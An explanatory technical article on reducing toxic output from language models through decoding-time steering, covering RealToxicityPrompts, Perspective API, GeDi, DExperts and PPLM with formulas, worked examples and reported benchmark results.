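# Steering language models away from toxic text with anti-experts and contrastive decoding

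## What does it mean to steer a model with toxic text?

Steering with an anti-expert reduces the toxic text that a language model writes by using a second model that is good at producing it. This second model, the anti-expert, is trained on insults and abuse or prompted to write them. While the first model, called the base model, writes, a program lowers the probability of words that the anti-expert would be likely to choose. The base model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. Researchers developed the main versions, GeDi, DExperts and self-debiasing, in 2020 and 2021, mostly on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Contrastive decoding is the general name for choosing each word by comparing the predictions of two or more models, or of one model under two prompts.

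### How a language model picks its next word

A language model such as GPT-2 writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. Logits can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. For a token *v* with logit *z*:

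$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its probability relative to every other token's by *e*, about 2.7. Subtracting one model's logits from another's therefore amounts to dividing probabilities, and most methods in this field rely on this.

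The program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

*DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose that only four tokens can follow and that the base model gives them these probabilities, invented to keep the arithmetic simple: "his" 0.40, "her" 0.35, "the" 0.24 and "xylophone" 0.01. None of these words is offensive, but "his" easily leads to the man grabbing his coat and leaving, while "her" easily leads to an assault. The base model will pick "her" about one time in three.

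*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so even an absurd continuation such as "xylophone" keeps a small one. Each such token does little harm by itself, but there are tens of thousands of them, and their combined probability is large enough to damage the text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Sampling from the full distribution gave gibberish, including the line of dialogue "Lunch, marge". Searching for the most probable continuation also failed, because the text repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

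Their remedy was to cut off the tail and sample from the rest. The nucleus is the smallet set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen share *p*, often 0.9. In the example, "his" and "her" together reach 0.75, and "the" brings the total to 0.99, so the nucleus holds those three and leaves out "xylophone". The program then divides each of the three probabilities by 0.99, which gives 0.404, 0.354 and 0.242, and samples from the result. Unlike a fixed cut-off, such as "the 40 most likely tokens", the nucleus changes size from word to word. Holtzman and colleagues put the usual range at one to a thousand candidates, small where the sentence allows only one ending and large where almost any noun would fit.

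For some years, it was unclear why such a crude cut worked. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a partial answer in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by proving that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token sampled has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text, which the model only approximates.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

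$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 25 equally likely tokens. Researchers who study steering usually score the generated text with a larger model and treat lower perplexity as a sign of greater fluency. Liu and colleagues, for instance, generated text with GPT-2 Large and scored it with GPT-2 XL, and the unsteered text had a perplexity of 25.45. But endlessly repetitive text also has very low perplexity, and Holtzman and colleagues argue that good generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, not as low as possible. A steering method that doubles perplexity has therefore probably damaged the prose, but a drop in perplexity isn't necessarily an improvement.

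### Toxic text from harmless prompts

Language models learn from web text, some of which is toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity classifier over GPT-2's training corpus and an open copy of it. The classifier flagged 4.3% of the documents in the original and 2.1% in the copy. At least 40,000 documents in GPT-2's training data were also linked on a single forum that Reddit later quarantined.

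To measure how much of this toxicity reappears in a model's output, Gehman and colleagues built what became the standard test. They took 100,000 sentences from the open web corpus, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as a prompt. The classifier scores about 77,000 of the prompts as non-toxic and about 22,000 as toxic. For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9, and the classifier scores each continuation between 0 and 1.

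The test yields two measures. The average maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For example, if the highest score is 0.62 for one prompt and 0.31 for another, the average maximum toxicity for the pair is 0.465 and the toxicity probability is 0.5.

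With non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. For GPT-3, the largest model in the test at 175 billion parameters, the figures were 0.52 and 0.50. Even a model set to imitate Wikipedia reached a toxicity probability of 0.44. Many of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

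These numbers sound worse than what a single user would experience, because they give the model 25 chances to produce toxic text. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk and each continuation were independent, a chance of about 2.6% per continuation would be enough to produce GPT-2's 48%. That rate is still high for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which tested a later and much larger model on the same prompts, notes that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be a serious problem for an application.

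All of these models and their scores are now outdated, but they still provide a useful baseline for the steering methods, which their inventors tested on GPT-2. Liu and colleagues measured 0.527 and 0.520 for unsteered GPT-2 Large on a sample of 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, and most comparisons in this literature start from similar figures.

### The judge and the training data

The classifier in the test is Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit that takes a piece of text and returns a toxicity score. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition comes from moderating comment sections, the service's original purpose. It covers swearing at a stranger better than it covers a calm argument for denying someone a job.

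Perspective was free from its launch in 2017 and became widely used. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. It scores each text without its context and has known biases. Jigsaw also retrained it without version numbers, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun the original test with Perspective.

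An anti-expert needs toxic text to learn from, and the usual supplier is also Jigsaw. Civil Comments, a company that ran comment sections for news sites, closed in 2017 and made its archive public. Jigsaw then paid for crowd workers to rate the comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments, each of which the raters marked as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". About 8% came out toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports ten raters per comment, and more than a hundred for some, though the sample entry in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* had only four. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, when a comment was a reply, the raters could not see the comment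 it replied to.

Each comment is labeled with the fraction of raters who found it toxic, so anyone using the data has to choose a cutoff. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none did. They left out the comments in between, which gave them about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones.

Borkan and colleagues used the rating guidelines that Jigsaw publishes for Perspective. An anti-expert trained on these comments therefore learns a definition of toxicity close to the one Perspective uses to score the test, which may account for part of its success.

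### Three uses for bad text

One way to make a language model less toxic is to discard toxic text, either by filtering it out before training or by training an existing model further on what is left, which is called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). But *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) points out that careful curation takes enormous effort at the scale that large models need, and that every new idea of acceptable behaviour may require a new dataset and a new model.

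A developer can also train the model to avoid toxic text. Unlikelihood training, for example, lowers the probability the model gives to tokens marked as bad. Like DAPT, it changes the model's weights.

One can also leave the base model unchanged, train a separate model on toxic text, and subtract that model's predictions from the base model's during generation. Gehman and colleagues came close to this in 2020. They trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic documents, only as a comparison for DAPT, and its toxicity probability on harmless prompts rose from 0.48 to 0.77. Near the end of their paper, they suggest that future work might use toxic documents as "negative examples" during generation, and a model like their toxic GPT-2 is one way to do that.

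Subtraction is appealing partly for practical reasons. It needs only the base model's output scores, so a small anti-expert can steer a large model that its user could never afford to retrain. A single number, the steering strength, sets how far the base model's predictions move, and the user can change it for each request. However, subtraction requires extra computation for every token.

Subtraction can also prevent toxic text that a list of forbidden words would allow. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from using any word on a list of slurs and profanities, its toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Schick and colleagues explain that such lists fall short because ordinary words, which can't be banned, are enough to build a hateful sentence. An anti-expert bases its predictions on the whole sentence so far, so it can make "her" less likely after "he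 grabbed" without doing the same in a sentence about her bicycle.

The example shows how. DExperts adds one more model to the anti-expert, an expert, which learns from non-toxic comments from the same source. Suppose that the two, given the same prompt, produce these probabilities, again invented:

| Next token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| her | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
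| the | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.149 |
| xylophone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The anti-expert gives "her" three times the probability that the expert does, and steering uses this difference. The expert gives higher probabilities than the anti-expert to "his" and "the", by factors of 1.8 and 2.3. The largest ratio is in the last row, where the expert gives "xylophone" ten times the anti-expert's probability, although both probabilities are tiny and unrelated to toxicity. A method that used only these ratios and ignored the base model's nucleus would boost "xylophone" the most.

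## How does GeDi judge each next word?

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", steers a large base model with a smaller class-conditional model, a language model that predicts text given a label, here "toxic" or "non-toxic". For every possible next token, GeDi calculates how likely the text is to be non-toxic with that token added. The less likely this is, the more GeDi lowers the base model's probability for that token. Because the smaller model can predict text under either label, it serves as both expert and anti-expert.

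### Writing under a label

The best-known class-conditional model of the time was CTRL, with 1.63 billion parameters, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, built at Salesforce. They put a label, which they call a control code, in front of every training sequence. The model then learns to predict each token from the tokens before it and from the label *c*:

$$P(x_{1:n} \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

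Most of the labels record where a text came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening "A knife" and the label for horror stories, CTRL wrote about a scream and a spider. When the label was changed to reviews, it wrote that the knife "does the job well" and gave it four stars.

Such a model could be trained on toxic and non-toxic comments and then generate harmless text under the non-toxic label, but it would tend to write comments whatever the user wanted, because a label stands for everything its texts have in common. For example, CTRL can write positively if the user adds a five-star rating to the review label, but it then produces a five-star product review, in one case of a hair product. Training on a much wider range of text would help, but CTRL took 140 gigabytes of text and two weeks on 256 processor cores, and a new kind of label requires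 more training.

Keskar and colleagues also ran their model in the opposite direction. Instead of choosing a label and generating text, they took a text and asked which label made it most probable. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

$$P(c \mid x) \propto P(x \mid c)\,P(c)$$

Here *P(c)* is the prior, the probability of the label before the text is considered. Setting it by the amount of training data under each label favoured the biggest sources too heavily, so all labels were treated as equally likely. The results were often sensible. For example, the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet was rated most typical of Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. But a small change in punctuation could change the result. "Global warming is a lie." was matched first to a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop the top match was a forum for simple explanations.

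### From writer to judge

Krause and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, also at Salesforce, applied the same calculation to every candidate for the next token. They let the large base model do the writing and used the class-conditional model only to judge. With two labels, non-toxic (*c*) and toxic (*c̄*), the probability that a text of *t* tokens belongs to the non-toxic class is

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} P_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t} P_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c) + P(\bar{c})\prod_{j=1}^{t} P_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}, \bar{c})}$$

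where the subscript *θ* marks the small class-conditional model. The last token, *x<sub>t</sub>*, is the candidate under consideration.

This comparison removes much of the drift. Both labels come from the same comment sections, so a phrase typical of online comments in general is about equally probable under either label. Such a phrase multiplies the numerator and the denominator by nearly the same amount, so its effect cancels out. The result mostly reflects the difference between toxic and non-toxic comments, and the base model provides the subject and style of the text.

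It also reduces the computation needed for each judgement. An ordinary classifier reads a text and returns one score. To compare every possible next token, a program would have to attach each one to the text and run the classifier about 50,000 times, once for every item in GPT-2's vocabulary, for each token it writes. A language model scores its whole vocabulary in a single run, so GeDi needs only two runs of the small model, one under each label. The products for the earlier tokens are the same for every candidate, so the program keeps them from the previous step and multiplies in one new factor. The small model and the base model must share a vocabulary, or their probabilities would refer to different tokens.

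### Length, strength and filtering

A product over many tokens makes Bayes' rule overconfident. Suppose that each of 100 tokens is only 5% more probable under the non-toxic label. The evidence multiplies to 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or odds of about 130 to 1, although no single word says much. By then hardly any next token could change the verdict, and steering would stop working. Krause and colleagues therefore scale the evidence by the length of the text. With equal priors, the class probability becomes

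$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t} + P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})^{\alpha/t}}$$

The exponent 1/*t* replaces the product with an average per token, and *α* is a scale that the model learns in training. This *α* is unrelated to the *α* in DExperts, which is a steering strength. In the example, if *α* is 1, the odds are again 1.05 to 1.

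The program then multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by its class probability, raised to a power *ω*:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

The exponent *ω* controls how strongly GeDi steers the base model. At 0, the base model's predictions are unchanged, and at 1, without length scaling, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues set it to 30.

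A class probability can't exceed 1, so the multiplication never raises a token's weight. A strongly toxic token can lose almost all of its weight, while a token that is certain to be harmless keeps what it had. Harmless tokens become more likely only when the program rescales the weights to sum to 1, because other tokens have lost weight.

Last comes a filter, which removes the worst candidates altogether. The program ranks all tokens by class probability, from least to most toxic, and goes down the list until the steered probabilities of the tokens it has passed add up to a set share, which a setting named *ρ* controls. Call this group *V<sub>ρ</sub>*. The program also keeps every token whose class probability is above a threshold *τ*, since there is no reason to ban a token that is almost certainly harmless:

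$$V_{\text{keep}} = V_\rho \,\cup\, \{\,v : P(c \mid x_{<t}, v) > \tau\,\}$$

All other tokens get a probability of zero. This filter drops tokens that the small model classifies as toxic, whereas nucleus sampling drops tokens that are improbable under the base model.

### "Her" and "xylophone" again

The invented numbers for "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" can illustrate these steps if the expert's column is read as the small model's output under the non-toxic label and the anti-expert's column as its output under the toxic label. With equal priors, and looking only at the new token, the probability of the non-toxic class is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.25 for "her" and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64, for "his".

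With *ω* = 2, "her" has a weight of 0.35 × 0.25², or about 0.022, and "his" has a weight of 0.40 × 0.643², or about 0.165. Dividing each weight by 0.311, the total for all four tokens, gives the new probabilities.

| Next token | Base model | Class probability | Steered, *ω* = 2 | Steered, *ω* = 30 | *ω* = 30 with length scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.40 | 0.643 | 0.531 | 0.001 | 0.440 |
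| her | 0.35 | 0.250 | 0.070 | under 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.022 |
| the | 0.24 | 0.695 | 0.373 | 0.008 | 0.386 |
| xylophone | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.027 | 0.991 | 0.152 |

At *ω* = 2 the method does what its user wants. "Her" falls from 35% to 7%, and most of its share goes to "his" and "the". "Xylophone" also rises, but only to just under 3%.

At *ω* = 30, "xylophone" takes 99% of the probability, and "her" and every other word have almost disappeared. The class probabilities of "xylophone" and "his" differ by a factor of only 1.41, but 1.41 to the 30th power is about 33,000, far more than the base model's 40-to-1 preference for "his". "His" is not a toxic word, but GeDi gave it a somewhat lower probability of being harmless than "xylophone", which neither kind of commenter would use here, and the high power magnified that small difference enough to almost rule out "his".

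Length scaling makes a strength of 30 usable. The last column assumes that the new token is the ninth in the text, that the first eight fit both labels equally well and that *α* is 1. Each token's evidence then counts for a ninth as much, so the class probabilities are close together, ranging from 0.47 for "her" to 0.56 for "xylophone". Raising them to the 30th power still cuts "her" to 2% but leaves "his" and "the" as possible choices. If *ρ* is set so that the filter keeps at least 90% of the probability, "her" is removed entirely, because the other three tokens add up to 98%.

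"Xylophone" stays at 15%, however, and the filter can't remove it because it has the highest class probability of any candidate. An actual model would give such a word far less than 1% to begin with, but the tail of its distribution contains thousands of them, and the small model's class probabilities for them are based on very little evidence. The base model's own probability is the only part of GeDi's formulas that reflects whether a token makes sense, and a high steering strength can outweigh it.

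Dividing by length also weakens steering as the text grows. If the new token were the ninetieth and *α* were still 1, steering would raise the odds of "his" against "her" only from 1.1 to about 1.5. A larger learned *α* can offset this, but the same value has to work at both the start and the end of a text.

### Training the small model

Krause and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, to guide GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. Their training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts. The generative part is the one CTRL uses. For *N* training texts, where text *i* has *T<sub>i</sub>* tokens and the label *c<sup>(i)</sup>*, it is the average of the texts' losses per token, *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*:

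$$\ell_i = -\frac{\log P_\theta\big(x_{1:T_i}^{(i)} \mid c^{(i)}\big)}{T_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_g = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_N}{N}$$

*L<sub>g</sub>* trains the model to predict text under each label, and without it the probabilities in Bayes' rule would be meaningless. But it is a weak way to train the model to distinguish the labels. Most of what makes a comment predictable is ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which toxic and non-toxic comments share, so a model can score well on *L<sub>g</sub>* while almost ignoring the label.

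The discriminative part addresses this by scoring the model as a classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta\big(c^{(i)} \mid x_{1:T_i}^{(i)}\big)$$

The probability inside the logarithm is the length-scaled class probability from above. To lower this loss, the model has to make each text more probable under its true label than under the other one. A model that already finds a toxic comment likely under the toxic label, for instance, gains by finding it less likely under the non-toxic label. A weight *λ* between 0 and 1 combines the two parts:

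$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_g + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

Krause and colleagues used *λ* = 0.6 and compared it with *λ* = 1, which is purely generative training.

### Books, insults and speed

Krause and colleagues tested whether a class-conditional model drifts less towards the style of its training data when it judges words than when it writes them under a label. They trained the model on film reviews labelled positive or negative, then gave it openings from books. When it wrote the continuations itself under the positive label, they tended to turn into film reviews. When it only guided GPT-2 XL, the continuations became more positive and were less likely to read like reviews. Because the model was the same in both cases, the difference comes from the use of Bayes' rule and the base model. This matters for toxicity too, since few people want a model whose text reads like online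 comments.

GeDi also worked with labels that were absent from the small model's training data. After training on only four news topics, it could steer text towards a new topic from a single keyword.

Human raters scored the toxicity of 100 samples from each model on a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (toxic). Unsteered GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45, while GeDi averaged 1.17 with the mixed loss and 1.13 with purely generative training. Because the scale starts at 1, GeDi removed roughly 60 to 70% of the toxicity that the raters saw. On a five-point scale for linguistic quality, the mixed loss scored 3.44 and purely generative training scored 3.25. Krause and colleagues conclude that GeDi made GPT-2 XL less toxic without making it write worse.

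The drop from 1.45 is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.04-point gap in toxicity between the two versions of GeDi is too small. Over 100 samples, it amounts to four ratings that differ by a single step. On this evidence, the discriminative loss didn't make the text safer, though it may have made it read better. A hundred samples are also too few to measure rare failures well. When Liu and colleagues later ran GeDi on 10,000 prompts, it did worse than their own DExperts.

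GeDi's clearest advantage over PPLM was speed. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues had introduced PPLM a year earlier in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). PPLM attaches a small classifier to the base model. Before each new token, it calculates how to shift the model's stored activations, its internal record of the text so far, so that the classifier finds more of the wanted attribute. It usually repeats this three to ten times before sampling a token, each time running backwards through the base model to find the direction of the shift.

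PPLM's classifier has only about a thousand parameters per attribute, but it can work well. Dathathri and colleagues trained one on toxic comments and tested it on prompts that an earlier team had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Results were mixed on plain prompts that only named a group of people. Toxic outputs fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

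All this work at every token takes time. Krause and colleagues measured the seconds that each method needs per token with GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Seconds per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 0.060 |
| GeDi | 0.095 |
| PPLM | 3.116 |

GeDi slows generation by a factor of about 1.6, compared with about 50 for PPLM. A continuation of 20 tokens takes about two seconds with GeDi and a minute with PPLM. Generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, one at a time, would take five or six days with GeDi and six months with PPLM.

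Dathathri and colleagues had given a reason to accept such drawbacks. They concluded that changing a model's internal state is more effective than reweighting its output, after comparing PPLM with weighted decoding, which, like GeDi, changes only the output probabilities. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 61.1% of PPLM's samples but only 18.9% of those from weighted decoding, close to the 19.3% for unsteered GPT-2 in a separate comparison. For topics, the gap between the two methods was smaller, 47.8% against 35.7%. Dathathri and colleagues also noted that when the attribute is a list of topic words, reweighting can favour only the words on the list.

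GeDi's results suggest that that conclusion doesn't hold in general. GeDi also reweights only the output, but its small model scores every token in the vocabulary given the whole text so far. The earlier attempts may therefore have been weak because of how they chose the weights, and a second language model turned out to choose them much better. However, the second model takes up memory, while PPLM's thousand parameters take up hardly any. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), also from Salesforce, later addressed this in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* by building the toxic model from the base model itself, with only a small set of extra weights trained on toxic text.

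## How does DExperts subtract a toxic model?

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", steers a base model with an expert and an anti-expert. At every token, it subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and adds a multiple of the difference to the base model's logits. Unlike GeDi, it doesn't first work out how likely the text is to be non-toxic.

### Training the expert and the anti-expert

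Liu and colleagues made both models by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2, one on the 1.4 million non-toxic Jigsaw comments and the other on the 160,000 toxic ones. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 news sites, according to Hugging Face. Each copy trained for a single pass through its comments on next-token prediction, the same task used to train GPT-2 originally. The training text includes no labels, and the training has no equivalent of GeDi's discriminative loss.

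Training takes little compute. On one graphics card, the smallest anti-expert (124 million parameters) took 18 minutes and the largest (774 million) took an hour and 37 minutes. The experts took between three and fifteen hours because the non-toxic comments contain nine times as many tokens as the toxic ones.

Liu and colleagues want the expert mainly as a match for the anti-expert. It doesn't have to be free of social bias, which they consider impossible for a language model. Both models have learned to write like news-site commenters, so whatever is typical of such comments in general cancels out, as it does in GeDi.

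### From three sets of logits to one token

To write one token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the base model on the text so far and finds the nucleus, with *p* = 0.9 in the experiments. It sets the logit of every token outside the nucleus to minus infinity, which rules that token out.
2. It runs the expert and the anti-expert on the same text.
3. For each token in the nucleus, it subtracts the anti-expert's logit from the expert's, multiplies the difference by the steering strength *α* and adds the result to the base model's logit.
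4. It applies softmax and draws a token at random, without a second cut.

If *z′* stands for the base model's logits after the cut, *z*<sup>+</sup> for the expert's and *z*<sup>−</sup> for the anti-expert's, the steered distribution is

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z'_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

Because subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities, the same rule within the nucleus is

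$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fraction multiplies the token's weight. If the expert assigns a token three times the probability that the anti-expert does, the multiplier is 3, and if both assign it the same probability, the multiplier is 1, leaving the weight unchanged. The exponent *α* moves the multiplier further from 1 when *α* is above 1 and closer to 1 when *α* is between 0 and 1. When *α* is 0, only the base model's nucleus sampling remains.

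GeDi combines the same kind of predictions differently. If the fraction is *r*, GeDi's class probability for a single new token, with equal priors, is *r* / (1 + *r*). For a very toxic token, *r* is close to zero and the two multipliers are almost the same. For a harmless token, GeDi's multiplier levels off at 1, but *r* can keep growing. DExperts can therefore raise a token's weight without limit as well as lower it, which is why it has to restrict the choice to the nucleus first.

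Both models read the whole text so far, but DExperts applies the multiplier only to the next token, so evidence doesn't accumulate as the text gets longer. The method therefore needs no length scaling, and an *α* of 2 has the same strength at the ninetieth token as at the ninth.

### The example at a strength of 2

Liu and colleagues chose *α* = 2 for detoxification after comparing toxicity and fluency at values from 1.0 to 2.2. The invented probabilities for "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" illustrate how strong that setting is.

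The expert gives "her" a probability of 0.20 and the anti-expert gives it 0.60, so its multiplier is 1/3, or 1/9 when squared. This lowers the weight of "her" from 0.35 to about 0.039. The multiplier for "his" is 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8, or 3.24 when squared, which raises its weight from 0.40 to 1.296. "The" ends up with a weight of 1.250. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.585 gives the third column of numbers below.

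| Next token | Nucleus only | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 | *α* = 2, anti-expert only | *α* = 2, no nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.404 | 0.520 | 0.501 | 0.580 | 0.362 |
| her | 0.354 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| the | 0.242 | 0.396 | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.349 |
| xylophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.279 |

The probability of "her" falls from 35% to 1.5%, but not to zero, because DExperts has no equivalent of GeDi's filter and never bans a token in the nucleus. The last few percentage points matter a great deal in the standard test. At 1.5%, "her" would still appear at least once in about a third of all sets of 25 continuations. At *α* = 1, where its probability is 8.4%, it would appear in almost nine sets out of ten.

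The last column shows what would happen without the nucleus cut. At *α* = 2, the weight of "xylophone" grows a hundredfold, and more than a quarter of the continuations would use it. Cutting after the subtraction wouldn't prevent this, because "his", "the" and "xylophone" would together hold 99% of the steered probability. The new nucleus would keep "xylophone" and drop "her".

In a presentation of the method, Liu and colleagues compare GPT-2's outputs with and without DExperts. Without steering, the man grabbed "her hand" and gripped it as she tried to pull away. With DExperts, he grabbed "the car keys off the hook on the wall" and fled. The paper shows the effect of the steering strength, *α*, with a more suggestive prompt about a couple in a photo booth. The prompt breaks off as the woman watches the man do something, and GPT-2 without steering continued it with a sex scene. At *α* = 1,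 she watched him "go about his daily chores like a good girlfriend should", which is tamer but still a sexist cliché. At *α* = 2, he played drums on a rooftop patio with his band.

### Subtracting the anti-expert alone

Non-toxic comments with labels aren't always available, so Liu and colleagues also tried the method without an expert. The base model takes the expert's place, which means replacing *z*<sup>+</sup> with *z* in the formula:

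$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z_t - \alpha\,z_t^{-}\big)$$

In the example, this version leaves "her" with a probability of 6.7%, more than four times as much as the full method. The base model gives "her" a fairly high probability, 0.35, and dividing that by the anti-expert's 0.60 gives a multiplier of 0.58 instead of the full method's one third.

The formula also strengthens any strong tendency of the base model that the anti-expert doesn't share. Written with probabilities, it divides the base model's probability, raised to the power 1 + *α*, by the anti-expert's, raised to the power *α*. At *α* = 2, the base model's probability is cubed, and the anti-expert offsets this only for tokens to which it also gives high probability.

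### Results on harmless prompts

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They compared DExperts with GeDi, PPLM, DAPT and the non-toxic expert used alone. For DAPT, they trained GPT-2 further on 63 million tokens from the least toxic 2% of an open web corpus. The column for distinct trigrams gives the number of different three-word sequences among a prompt's 25 continuations, relative to their length. A low value means that the continuations resemble one another.

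| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
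| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

With the large pair, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to about 13%. If all prompts carried the same risk and continuations were independent, the share of continuations that were toxic would have fallen from roughly one in 35 to one in 180. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32. DAPT raised it about as much but left almost three times as many prompts with a toxic continuation.

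A large model doesn't need an equally large anti-expert. The size of the pair hardly affected toxicity. The small expert and anti-expert each have less than a sixth of the base model's parameters, yet they reduced toxicity at least as well as the large ones. They raised perplexity more, to 38. Since all three pairs ran at the same *α*, the small pair may simply have changed the base model's predictions more, and a slightly higher *α* might have given the large pair similar results.

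On its own, the non-toxic expert is poor at generating safe text. Although it was trained on 1.4 million comments that no rater called toxic, it still produced some text that Perspective scored as toxic for 46% of the prompts. Yet adding it to the anti-expert cut the toxicity probability from 0.191 to 0.128 and perplexity from 52 to 32. The expert evidently helps by modeling comments without the toxicity, so that the subtraction removes little else.

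The table's comparison with GeDi is not entirely even. Liu and colleagues used the class-conditional model released by GeDi's inventors with the recommended settings, but chose the strength of their own method after looking at the trade-off. GeDi's recommended settings include a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. This pushes the text towards less expected words and may account for some of GeDi's perplexity of 60. Still, the gap in toxicity is wide, at 0.217 for GeDi and 0.128 for DExperts, and Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' predictions directly works better than turning them into class probabilities first. PPLM had little effect here, and it was so slow that they could try out its settings on only twenty prompts.

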